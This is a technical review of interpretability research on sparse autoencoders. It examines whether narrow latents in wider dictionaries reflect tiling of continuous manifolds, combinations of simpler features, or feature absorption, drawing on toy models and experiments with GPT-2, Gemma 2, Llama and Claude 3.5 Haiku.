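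These conditions are hard to meet. The bound on $\mu$ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a manifold that needs four dimensions, and it applies to the whole dictionary, including latents unrelated to the manifold. The second condition requires the right latents to exist already, which is much of what one would like to prove. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that training will lead to capture, or that tiling will follow when a condition fails.

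A standard autoencoder can also fail the test for capture on a circle even when it uses as few latents as possible, because its latents can only fire positively. Two latents can reach only the sector between their directions, so a dictionary needs at least three in the plane to reconstruct a full circle around the bias point. That is already more than the definition of capture allows. It also violates the theorem's bound, because any three directions in a plane include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. The problem doesn't arise in the theorem because matching pursuit can use negative coefficients. Similarly, Fel and colleagues leave the ReLU out of their own method because it would restrict each group of directions to a cone.

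### A test with known manifolds

To see which of these outcomes training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each type and placed the resulting 48 instances at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They centred each instance and scaled it to the same average size so that no shape would dominate the loss. For circles, spheres, disks and segments, the variants differed only in size, so after scaling, the six variants of each type were identical except for orientation.

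Each test point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The autoencoders were TopK models with 512 latents, trained on two million points. Their sparsity budgets (the number of latents allowed to fire) ranged from 3 to 25.

The main measurement was a restricted $R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that a reconstruction explains. For one manifold at a time, the procedure goes as follows:

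1. Select the test points where the manifold is active, along with its true contribution to each.
2. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in that contribution, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are $n$ latents.
3. Switch off all the other latents and rebuild the contribution from these $n$, using the activations that the autoencoder actually produced.
4. Compare the result with the true contribution.

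If $R^2$ is close to 1 when $n$ equals the dimension of the manifold's subspace, the dictionary has captured the manifold.

Capture was best at a budget of about four and worse at lower or higher budgets. At lower budgets, the manifolds were shattered across unrelated groups of latents, and different manifolds shared latents. At high budgets, many redundant latents fired at each point and each became less specific, an effect called dilution. The manifolds and the dictionary width stayed the same throughout, so changing the budget alone could move a dictionary from one regime to another.

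It is a little surprising that the peak falls at a budget of four, which leaves only one latent per manifold. The eight types need between one and four dimensions each, 2.6 on average, so spanning four manifolds at once should take about ten latents. The Ising couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly at budgets of roughly 8 to 16, which is closer to this estimate. It seems more certain that dictionaries do best in some middle range than exactly where that range lies.

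The test was also fairly easy. The 48 subspaces add up to 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available, so the manifolds were not strictly in superposition, although random placement still made them overlap somewhat. A language model presumably packs its features much more tightly.

Fel and colleagues later ran a similar test on artificial manifolds, with a stricter score for how well a single dictionary unit recovers each manifold. An ordinary TopK autoencoder reached an $R^2$ of about 0.53, out of a best achievable 0.99. Fel and colleagues describe its latents as shattering each manifold that has more than one dimension.

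### Real dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where each activation has 4,096 dimensions. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of general text: the standard kind with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs), JumpReLU (which learns a firing threshold for each latent), and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries together). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and in most of them between 64 and 256 latents fired per token. They analyzed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

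To obtain manifolds, the researchers wrote sentence templates and varied one quantity at a time. For example, 150 sentences each gave a temperature in Fahrenheit, 99 gave a person's age and 199 gave a year. They took the activation at the last token of each sentence and applied the restricted $R^2$ test.

Explained variance rose as more latents were allowed and levelled off only well beyond the dimension of each manifold's subspace, so no small group of latents was enough to capture a manifold. The latents they examined fired over limited, overlapping stretches of a manifold, and their activations rose and fell smoothly. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the team works, gives the temperature scale as an example. A latent labelled as cold weather and its effects fires at one end, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

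Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these dictionaries are in the dilution regime. That supports part of the tiling view, because many latents respond to only a limited region of a continuous quantity. But it counts against the idea that each latent has one region to itself and that a larger dictionary simply has smaller regions.

The selection procedure may overstate the number of latents in this result. Once it chooses a latent, it removes everything along that latent's direction, including the part on the opposite side of the bias point. Suppose four latents at right angles encode a circle perfectly. After two choices, the procedure has removed the whole plane, so it no longer favours the remaining two latents over unrelated ones, yet the chosen two explain only half the variance. On real data, this could make the curve level off at a higher number of latents, even for a dictionary that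 needs few to capture a manifold. The published curve is also an average over manifolds and architectures, so it could hide individual manifolds that a dictionary captures well. The overlapping firing ranges are evidence for dilution that doesn't depend on the selection procedure.

High budgets caused dilution in the artificial data, and the Llama dictionaries had budgets of at least 64. Nobody knows how many manifolds are active on a typical Llama token, so it is also unclear whether 64 is high enough to cause dilution there. Results from a sparser dictionary might look more like shattering.

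Some of the latents are also hard to describe as patches. On the manifold for years, most dictionaries learned latents for the last digit, which fire on one year in every ten, alongside latents that carry information about the decade. If the years lie on a helix that turns once per decade, a last-digit latent covers one side of the helix and is part of a tiling. But the last digit is also a sub-concept, so the same latent could support the refinement view.

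Bhalla and colleagues found that the decoder directions of different autoencoders aligned only weakly, but that activations on the points of a given manifold aligned strongly. They infer that the dictionaries have the manifold's geometry in common. This would be expected if each dictionary tiles the same continuous feature in its own way. But as they point out, the result is partly guaranteed, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their geometry.

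The study shows that narrow latents cover parts of continuous features at a given width, but it leaves open whether tiling is why latents split as the width increases. It included two widths but never matched the latents of one to those of the other, so it doesn't show a broad temperature latent in the smaller dictionary being replaced by cold and hot latents in the larger one. For TopK and BatchTopK, only the narrower dictionaries passed the 85 percent threshold, according to the paper's variance figures.

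### The same manifold at different widths

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison in a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It studies how the model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers used crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that reads several layers at once, and found ten latents that respond to this count. In one prompt, a latent for roughly 35 to 55 characters was active together with one for roughly 45 to 65.

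The underlying representation is continuous. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. Two or three latents are active at a time, and together the ten reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder directions. When the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace, predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a line break, so the network does use this representation. The latents therefore tile a continuous feature in a production model, and they do so much more neatly than in the Llama cases.

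Yet dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, including how the ranges widen at higher counts. If finer tiling drove splitting, a larger dictionary should have divided the range from 35 to 55 into narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes where the ranges fall. The result may therefore not extend to manifolds with no starting point, such as circles. Another possible reason, based on the circle calculation, is that each extra latent reduces the loss by much less than the one before, so a dictionary may lower its loss more by using that latent for a concept it doesn't yet cover.

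The character-count latents did split in a different way. Three of them fire on the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one fires on lines of every width, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found separate latents that tile the range of line widths. The latent that fires more on wide lines therefore looks more like a combination of character count and line width than a smaller piece of the character count.

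## The view that split latents are combinations of simpler features

Demian Till argued in 2024 that many narrow latents are combinations of simpler features that often occur together. The latent that mixed character count with line width fits this third explanation of splitting. On this view, a larger dictionary looks more detailed because it has more latents to represent combinations, even if the network has no finer features.

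### Why a combination can get its own latent

Till imagines a network with three features. The first two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. A dictionary with three latents could have one for each feature. Or it could instead have one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, leaving none for feature 3.

The trade-off is easy to calculate if the features have perpendicular directions and always occur at strength 1. When features 1 and 2 are both present, two separate latents give an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.41. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that contain both common features and $r$ the share that contain the rare one. If reconstruction is otherwise exact, the second dictionary has a lower loss when

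$$\lambda\,(2-\sqrt{2})\,q > (1-\lambda)\,r$$

The left side is the L1 penalty saved by the combined latent. The right side is the net increase in loss from missing feature 3, which adds 1 to the error but avoids a penalty of $\lambda$ each time the feature occurs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined latent gives a lower loss if the combination is more than about 15 times as common as feature 3.

A fourth latent would remove the conflict, since the dictionary could then represent feature 3 and still keep the combination. But widening the dictionary doesn't reliably recover the simple features. Till points out that if features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the extra latents may represent different mixtures of the two.

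Spare latents therefore matter a great deal. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues with four independent features and four latents, the autoencoder learned exactly one latent per feature. The most common pairs occurred together on 1.25 percent of inputs, while every feature occurred on at least 5 percent, so giving up a feature for a pair would have been a bad trade at any moderate penalty. (When one feature occurred only alongside another, the result was absorption, a related effect of sparsity.)

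The encoder also has to keep the two single-feature latents silent when both features are present. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of the features, three ReLU latents can do this:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

With one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and a third for both together, exactly one latent fires when either or both features are present, as long as every feature has strength 0 or 1. But if feature 1 occurs alone at strength 2, the third latent fires too, even though feature 2 is absent. Latents for combinations should therefore be easier to learn when features are simply on or off than when they vary in strength.

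### "The" in physics

Till applied the argument to the many latents for "the". The network may have one feature for the word and others for topics such as mathematics or topology. A small dictionary would have room for a common combination like "the" in mathematics, and a larger one could add rarer combinations like "the" in topology.

This would also explain why the latents cluster. If each latent is an equal mix of the same "the" direction and its own topic direction, and all these directions are perpendicular, any two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues attributed the clusters to the latents' similar effects on the output, so we can't tell from the clusters alone which account is right.

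Bricken and colleagues had considered a version of this problem by comparing local and compositional codes. A local code has a separate unit for each pair of word and topic, such as "the" in physics, while a compositional code has one unit for "the" and another for physics, and activates both. For 100 words and 100 topics, a local code needs 10,000 units with one active at a time, and a compositional code needs 200 with two active. They hadn't expected to find hundreds of units for "the", and they accept that the L1 penalty may push a dictionary too far towards the local code, because that code is sparser. In that case, a better method might find compositional features in the same network.

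But they think the network itself probably uses a local code to some extent, because that allows sharper predictions. In their one-layer model, separate features for "the" and physics can only add their contributions to the score of each possible next token, and adding scores multiplies odds. Suppose "the" makes "Lagrangian" 20 times more likely relative to tokens that neither feature affects, and a physics context does the same. Together they make it 400 times more likely. If the right factor after "the" in a physics text is 2,000, the two features can't supply it without distorting predictions where only one of them is present, but a separate unit for the combination can.

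This reply is convincing for some combinations. Bricken and colleagues mention "die", which is an article in German but refers to death or dice in English, so the word and the language need to interact. It is less clear how much a simple sum would miss for "the" in physics. The base64 digit latent looks like a sum, since a general base64 feature plus a feature that makes another digit unlikely would give much the same predictions. The reply is strongest for a one-layer model, because its neurons are the last place where word and topic can interact. In a deeper network, later layers could combine two features that an earlier layer keeps separate.

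The disagreement can be tested by measuring logit weights. If the decoder direction for "the" in physics is a weighted sum of a "the" direction and a physics direction, its logit weights are the same weighted sum of those two directions' logit weights. A latent that encodes a special prediction for the combination must have a component outside that sum in its decoder direction.

### Stitching latents into a smaller dictionary

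Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by moving latents from one dictionary to another, a method they call SAE stitching. An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum of contributions, so it is possible to add one more latent from a larger dictionary, keeping that latent's own encoder and decoder:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\,d_j$$

The full method also averages the two dictionaries' biases, but these were nearly identical. If adding latent $j$ lowers the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it raises the error, the stitched dictionary is probably adding the same content twice.

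Testing every set of latents this way would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used their cosine threshold of 0.7 as a shortcut. They called latents below it "novel" latents and those above it "reconstruction" latents.

A simple case shows why the threshold is about there. Suppose the inserted latent writes a direction of length one, and an old latent with cosine $c$ to it already supplies as much of that direction as it can. The squared error is $1-c^2$ before the insertion and $c^2$ afterwards, with both active, so the insertion reduces the error only if $c$ is below 0.71.

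*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the method, gives the results of adding each latent from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents to one with 768.

| Class by decoder cosine | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (0.7 or below) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By this rule, 43 percent of the larger dictionary's latents were novel. The post's overall figures are about 35 percent novel and 65 percent reconstruction. But nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, and counting them as new would raise the share for this pair to 59 percent. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10 percent, which is good evidence that some latents are new. One of them fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary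 is only about 0.3.

The reconstruction latents matter more for Till's argument. Leask and colleagues linked each one to all the old latents it resembled, then swapped one linked group at a time. The swaps generally raised the error but almost always lowered L0. A clean split leaves L0 unchanged, whereas replacing two active latents with one composite lowers it. L0 would also fall if the new latents stopped firing weakly on irrelevant inputs, so this result is only suggestive. More direct evidence is that some latents in the larger dictionary closely resembled several in the smaller one, as a combination would.

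The same table contains some evidence against widespread composition. An equal mix of three perpendicular existing latents counts as novel under the rule, but inserting such a mix should raise the error because the dictionary already contains its parts. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error. Combinations of three or more existing latents therefore seem to have been rare in this pair, although a dictionary of 768 latents may lack many of the parts.

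They may be more common in Gemma 2 2B, where inserting a new latent tended to raise the error even when its cosine with an old latent was only slightly above about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.4, one old latent accounts for 16 percent of the new latent's squared length. If adding the new latent still duplicates existing content, several old latents probably cover that content together.

### Breaking decoder directions into parts

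A more direct way to look for composites is to take the decoder directions themselves apart. The method first appeared in a 2024 post by Bart, Michael and Patrick, who all also worked on the later paper with Leask as first author. A meta-SAE is a second sparse autoencoder that trains on the decoder directions of the first:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder on a language model's activations. Theirs had 49,152 latents and used a middle layer of GPT-2 small.
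2. Treat its 49,152 decoder directions as the new training data. No text or activations are involved from here on.
3. Train a second autoencoder to rebuild each direction from a much smaller dictionary of "meta-latents". Theirs had 2,304, with an average of four active per direction.
4. Label each meta-latent by finding what the original latents that use it have in common.

The small dictionary can't store every direction separately, so it has to find components that many of them share. For a latent that fires on references to Einstein, the post lists these:

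| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

To check such decompositions at scale, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

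The meta-SAE explained only 55.47 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. For Einstein, the squares of the six activations add up to 0.37, so if the meta-latents were perpendicular, they would account for only about 37 percent of the direction's squared length. Bart and colleagues say the rest might be unique to Einstein or might break down further. Any special prediction of the kind Bricken and colleagues describe would also have to be in this remainder.

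Bart and colleagues also traced how a latent split as the dictionary grew, using one meta-SAE trained on the pooled decoder directions of eight dictionaries. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" contained a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, it split into seven latents, most of which combined that meta-latent with others. The latent for "talk" as a noun added a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence added one for imperatives.

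Till's account predicts exactly this, but the training data partly explain it. A direction found in the small dictionaries tends to recur in the larger ones, so it appears several times in the training data and is likely to get its own meta-latent. Bart and colleagues suspect this is largely why broad latents had fewer parts.

### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues use these two methods to argue that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Meta-SAEs break the latents of large dictionaries into parts resembling the latents of smaller ones, which suggests that the large dictionaries' latents are not atomic. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from ordinary small dictionaries and retrained the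 encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

They conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and that researchers should choose a width to suit their task. When they used one latent at a time to classify text by properties such as language or sentiment, dictionary size affected accuracy differently across datasets, and the best width varied. Shi and colleagues treat the result as qualifying earlier work that took individual latents as units.

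The argument that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the argument that their latents break down into simpler parts. The second argument depends on what counts as breaking a direction into parts, and a meta-SAE with as many latents as the original dictionary could learn the original latents again. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and did not test very large dictionaries, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. A network could have such units even if dictionaries of every width fail to isolate them.

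### Shared parts without composition

A decoder direction that breaks down into parts shares components with other decoder directions. This would be true of combinations of simpler features, but also of true sub-concepts with a common parent. Suppose the network has distinct features for violins, drums and pianos, and each direction is an equal mix of a shared "instrument" direction and a component of its own, with all these components perpendicular. Any two of the directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a meta-SAE could find "instrument" as a shared part. The directions for a blue square and a blue circle also have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if each is an equal mix of perpendicular colour and shape directions.

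Some measures of composition have the same ambiguity. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce splitting and absorption, measures "feature composition" as the average of each latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent. Its method gets the best (lowest) score, which the paper takes as evidence that the latents are more atomic. However, the instruments and the coloured shapes would both score 0.5, so a lower score could mean that there are fewer composites or that the latents capture less of the real similarity between related features. Tiling creates the same ambiguity, since a latent at 45 degrees on a circle is an exact sum of latents at 0 and 90 degrees.

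Composites differ from siblings in how they reuse their parts. In the coloured-shape example, "square" combines with red and green as well as with blue, so the decoder directions should satisfy

$$d_{\text{blue square}} - d_{\text{blue circle}} = d_{\text{red square}} - d_{\text{red circle}}$$

Nine such combinations of three colours and three shapes span only five dimensions, whereas nine siblings that share a parent but each have an independent component span nine. In the Einstein example, one could check whether the difference between German and French scientists matches the difference between German and French composers. Finding a "German" component in one latent doesn't establish that these differences match.

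Even a perfect grid wouldn't prove that the network uses the parts separately. The network might have a local code whose directions form a grid because the combinations have similar effects. Interventions give more useful evidence, and Bart and colleagues provide a little. When they replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent in GPT-2, the model placed Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. They then edited only some of the meta-latents, removing those for cities, names starting with T and Japan, and adding one for features of Romance languages. This changed the language and currency, but the model still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

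This suggests that parts of a latent can have separate effects. But the researchers found the edit by trying every combination of meta-latents for the two cities, and they could not change some other combinations of attributes. One successful edit changed Tokyo's country to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us", which they found hard to explain.

A stronger test would replace a latent's decoder direction with the sum of its proposed parts and check whether the network's output stays the same across many texts. If it does, whatever the parts leave out has little effect, and the latent is a good candidate for a true composite. If the output changes in a way specific to the combination, the network is using information that the parts don't capture. Each part should also have its own effect when it occurs without the others.

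Another approach is to discourage decomposable latents during training. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 large alongside a meta-SAE, and penalized decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. At the best setting, the average strength of correlation between the firing of latents fell by 7.5 percent, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3 percent. At the strongest penalty, error rose by 13 to 20 percent and the correlations increased. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data.

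If decomposable latents are mostly composites, such a penalty should favour fewer and simpler ones. But in Levinson's examples, an ordinary dictionary had one latent for "too", while the penalised one had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". A latent for "let" similarly became three. These splits look more like real distinctions between senses than combinations separating into simpler features, although the new latents weren't all easier to interpret. On a test of how well a written description identifies a latent's real examples (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), the original "too" latent scored 0.73 and its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17.

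## Feature absorption: a broad latent that goes silent on some of its cases

A latent for a combination of features usually takes a place in the dictionary that a simpler feature could have had. But when one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent), a latent for the child alone is unnecessary, so the child's latent can represent the combination without taking up an extra place. The parent's latent then has nothing to add when the child is present, so it doesn't activate. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption.

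### Why going silent lowers the penalty

Let the parent feature have direction $u$ and the child direction $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. For example, $u$ could stand for "dog" and $v$ for whatever sets poodles apart from other dogs. If each feature has strength 1 when it occurs, a token with only the parent has activation $u$, and a token that also has the child has activation $u+v$.

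An accurate dictionary has one latent that writes $u$ and one that writes $v$, and both fire on a poodle token. In an absorbing dictionary, the poodle latent writes $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstructs the token by itself. As with a composite latent, this lowers L1 from 2 to 1.414 and L0 from 2 to 1 without changing the reconstruction.

The parent latent still has to fire on other dogs. Its encoder can manage this by subtracting the child's direction. With encoder weights $u-v$ and no bias, its activations on the two kinds of token are

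$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((u-v)\cdot u\big)=1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big((u-v)\cdot(u+v)\big)=1-1=0$$

The decoder direction is still $u$, so the latent writes "dog" but detects "dog and not poodle". If the latent goes silent on several children with perpendicular directions, its encoder needs a separate negative component for each.

Training can reach this state gradually. Chanin and colleagues analyse dictionaries that absorb a fraction $\delta$ of the parent, with parent encoder $u-\delta v$ and child decoder $v+\delta u$. Reconstruction stays exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, so L1 on a child token falls in a straight line from 2 to 1. If we hold its length at one, L1 becomes

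$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

| Fraction absorbed, $\delta$ | Parent latent | Child latent | L1 on a child token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.031 | 1.781 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.618 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

L1 falls with each row of the table, so even a small amount of absorption lowers the loss, and more lowers it further. The accurate dictionary is therefore not a local optimum. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary has absorption.

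### The toy model with a parent and a child

Chanin and colleagues used a toy model with four features that have perpendicular directions. One feature occurs on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder learned one latent for each. The researchers then produced absorption just by making one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did, still on 5 percent of inputs.

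The common feature's latent kept exactly the right decoder direction, but it stopped firing whenever the child feature was present. The child feature's latent decoded to the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features stayed accurate.

At these frequencies, an accurate parent latent and child latent together have an average L1 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the average is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414 = 0.271, about 10 percent less, and the parent latent misses one in five of its cases. The dictionary had a latent for every feature and the features' directions didn't overlap, so neither a shortage of latents nor interference can explain the missed cases.

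Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption less complete. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary, its latent still fired at 0.22 on inputs where the parent and child features both had strength 1. It fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. These figures match a child latent that adds about 0.78 units of the parent's direction for each unit of its own. The child latent can't change this ratio, so the parent latent fires weakly to supply any remainder. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

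Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another version, the child feature occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time. The parent latent fired at 1 when its feature occurred alone, but at only 0.67 when the child was also present.

Replacing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on a larger toy model with 12 features, and it also absorbed the parent feature. Only a limited number of latents can be active, so each time the parent latent stays silent, the autoencoder can use another latent to reconstruct something else.

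### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word, after showing it a few examples of the task. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. The weights of the S probe, for example, give a direction for "starts with S" that doesn't depend on any dictionary.

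In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". As a classifier, it has an F1 of 0.81. If it never fired on words that start with other letters, that score would mean it missed about 32 percent of the words that start with S.

Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", for example, even though the probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its cosine similarity with the probe direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on typical S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

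The researchers then checked whether the model uses that contribution. They switched off one latent at a time on the "short" token and measured the score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this measure by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. They repeated the test after removing the probe direction from latent 1085's contribution, so that switching the latent off left the letter information in place, and the effect disappeared.

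This is good evidence that the gap is an error in the dictionary. The network represents "starts with S" on this token and uses it to answer, but the information reaches the reconstruction through a latent that would naturally be labelled "short". But this is a single case, and the most detailed one in the paper.

Absorption is hard to notice from a latent's strongest examples because the errors are all on tokens where the latent doesn't fire. Everything that latent 6510 fires on can fit its label. Absorption also makes editing less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a latent that is already silent does nothing, but they don't report whether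 the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones.

### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" test into a metric that runs without someone inspecting each token:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find the latent, or the several split latents, that represent a letter.
2. Find the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all those latents are silent. If there are more than 200, sample 200.
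3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the correct answer.
4. Count a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly as positive}}$$

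The method finds split latents first, so it doesn't count a harmless split as absorption. For the letter L, a token counts as missed only when neither the lowercase nor the uppercase latent activates.

The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they expect other values in a fairly wide range to give similar results. The cosine threshold is weak by itself, because about one random direction in nine would pass it in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B's activations. Chanin and colleagues describe it as a filter that takes little compute, so most of the evidence has to come from the measured effect on the answer. Shi and colleagues note that the paper gives no estimate of false positives.

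The metric probably misses many cases, because it requires that the main latents not fire at all and that a single other latent dominate. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S. On 80 of them, the S latent is silent and one other latent supplies the first-letter information. On another 40, the S latent is silent and two latents supply it together, and on 60 more, the S latent fires only weakly. Absorption affects 180 words, or 18 percent, but the metric's value would be 8 percent. The partial absorption in the toy model would also score zero.

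The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model moves the letter from the word's own position to the position where it will answer. Changing the word's activation after that has little effect, whichever latents fire there. Chanin and colleagues think absorption continues in later layers. They suggest a version that could measure it by replacing the effect on the answer with the share of the probe direction that a latent supplies:

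$$\frac{f_i(x)\, d_i\cdot p}{x\cdot p}>\tau$$

Here $p$ is the probe direction and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. This version would work at any layer, and one could extend it to several absorbing latents or to a main latent that fires weakly. But it would no longer show that the model uses the information.

Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, absorption rose with both width and sparsity, and Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in autoencoders they trained on two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Shi and colleagues report that SAEBench also found an effect of width. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in every architecture except Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries.

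The effect of width makes sense if absorption needs a child latent, such as a latent for "short" that absorbs the letter S. A wider dictionary has latents for more individual words, and each of them can fire in place of a letter latent. Widening the dictionary can therefore add latents for narrow concepts but make broad latents less reliable.

These rates may not carry over to other concepts. A token is usually part of only one word, so latents for two different words rarely absorb the same letter at once. If an activation contained both "poodle" and "labrador" but represented "dog" only once, two fully absorbing latents would each add the "dog" direction, and the reconstruction would contain it twice. A broad concept should therefore be harder to absorb when its sub-concepts often occur together.

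### Two ways to make latents mutually exclusive

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general condition that holds at any local optimum of the L1 objective, assuming an ideal encoder. The condition doesn't require perpendicular features or a particular path towards absorption. It implies that two latents with different directions can't both be part of an optimal dictionary if one fires only while the other is active.

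For a pair of latents, the relevant part of the condition is

$$1-\cos\theta\ \le\ \frac{\text{largest activation of the child latent while the parent latent is silent}}{\text{average activation of the child latent over all inputs}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their decoder directions. If the child latent never fires without the parent latent, the right side is zero. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta$ is 1, which means that the two latents write the same direction. An accurate "dog" latent and an accurate "labrador" latent fail, because every labrador is a dog.

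The dictionary can satisfy the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. It can drop the "dog" latent and keep one latent per breed, which is full splitting. Or it can keep the "dog" latent but have it fire only on dogs that no breed latent covers, which is absorption. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

Under absorption, the parent's latent stays in use only if the parent sometimes occurs without a child that has its own latent. Suppose a sample contains 300 labradors, 200 poodles and 500 dogs of no stated breed, and the dictionary has latents for the two breeds. With the strengths and directions from the earlier example, accurate latents have a total L1 of 1,500. Absorption reduces this to 500 + 500 × 1.414 = 1,207, and the "dog" latent still fires on the 500 dogs of no stated breed. Now suppose those 500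 are all beagles, and the dictionary has a latent for beagles too. The total L1 would be 2,000 with accurate latents and 1,414 with breed latents alone. In the second case the "dog" latent never fires, so the dictionary can use it for something else.

This suggests that absorption can be a stage on the way to full splitting. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries give latents to rarer concepts. As the dictionary grows, each new narrow latent could therefore take over some of a broad latent's cases. The broad latent would disappear only if the narrow ones eventually covered all of them. Many broad latents would never disappear, because people often mention a general concept without a specific one, as when they write about dogs without mentioning a breed.

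Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among the 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated it. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent gave 77 million pairs and still no violations.

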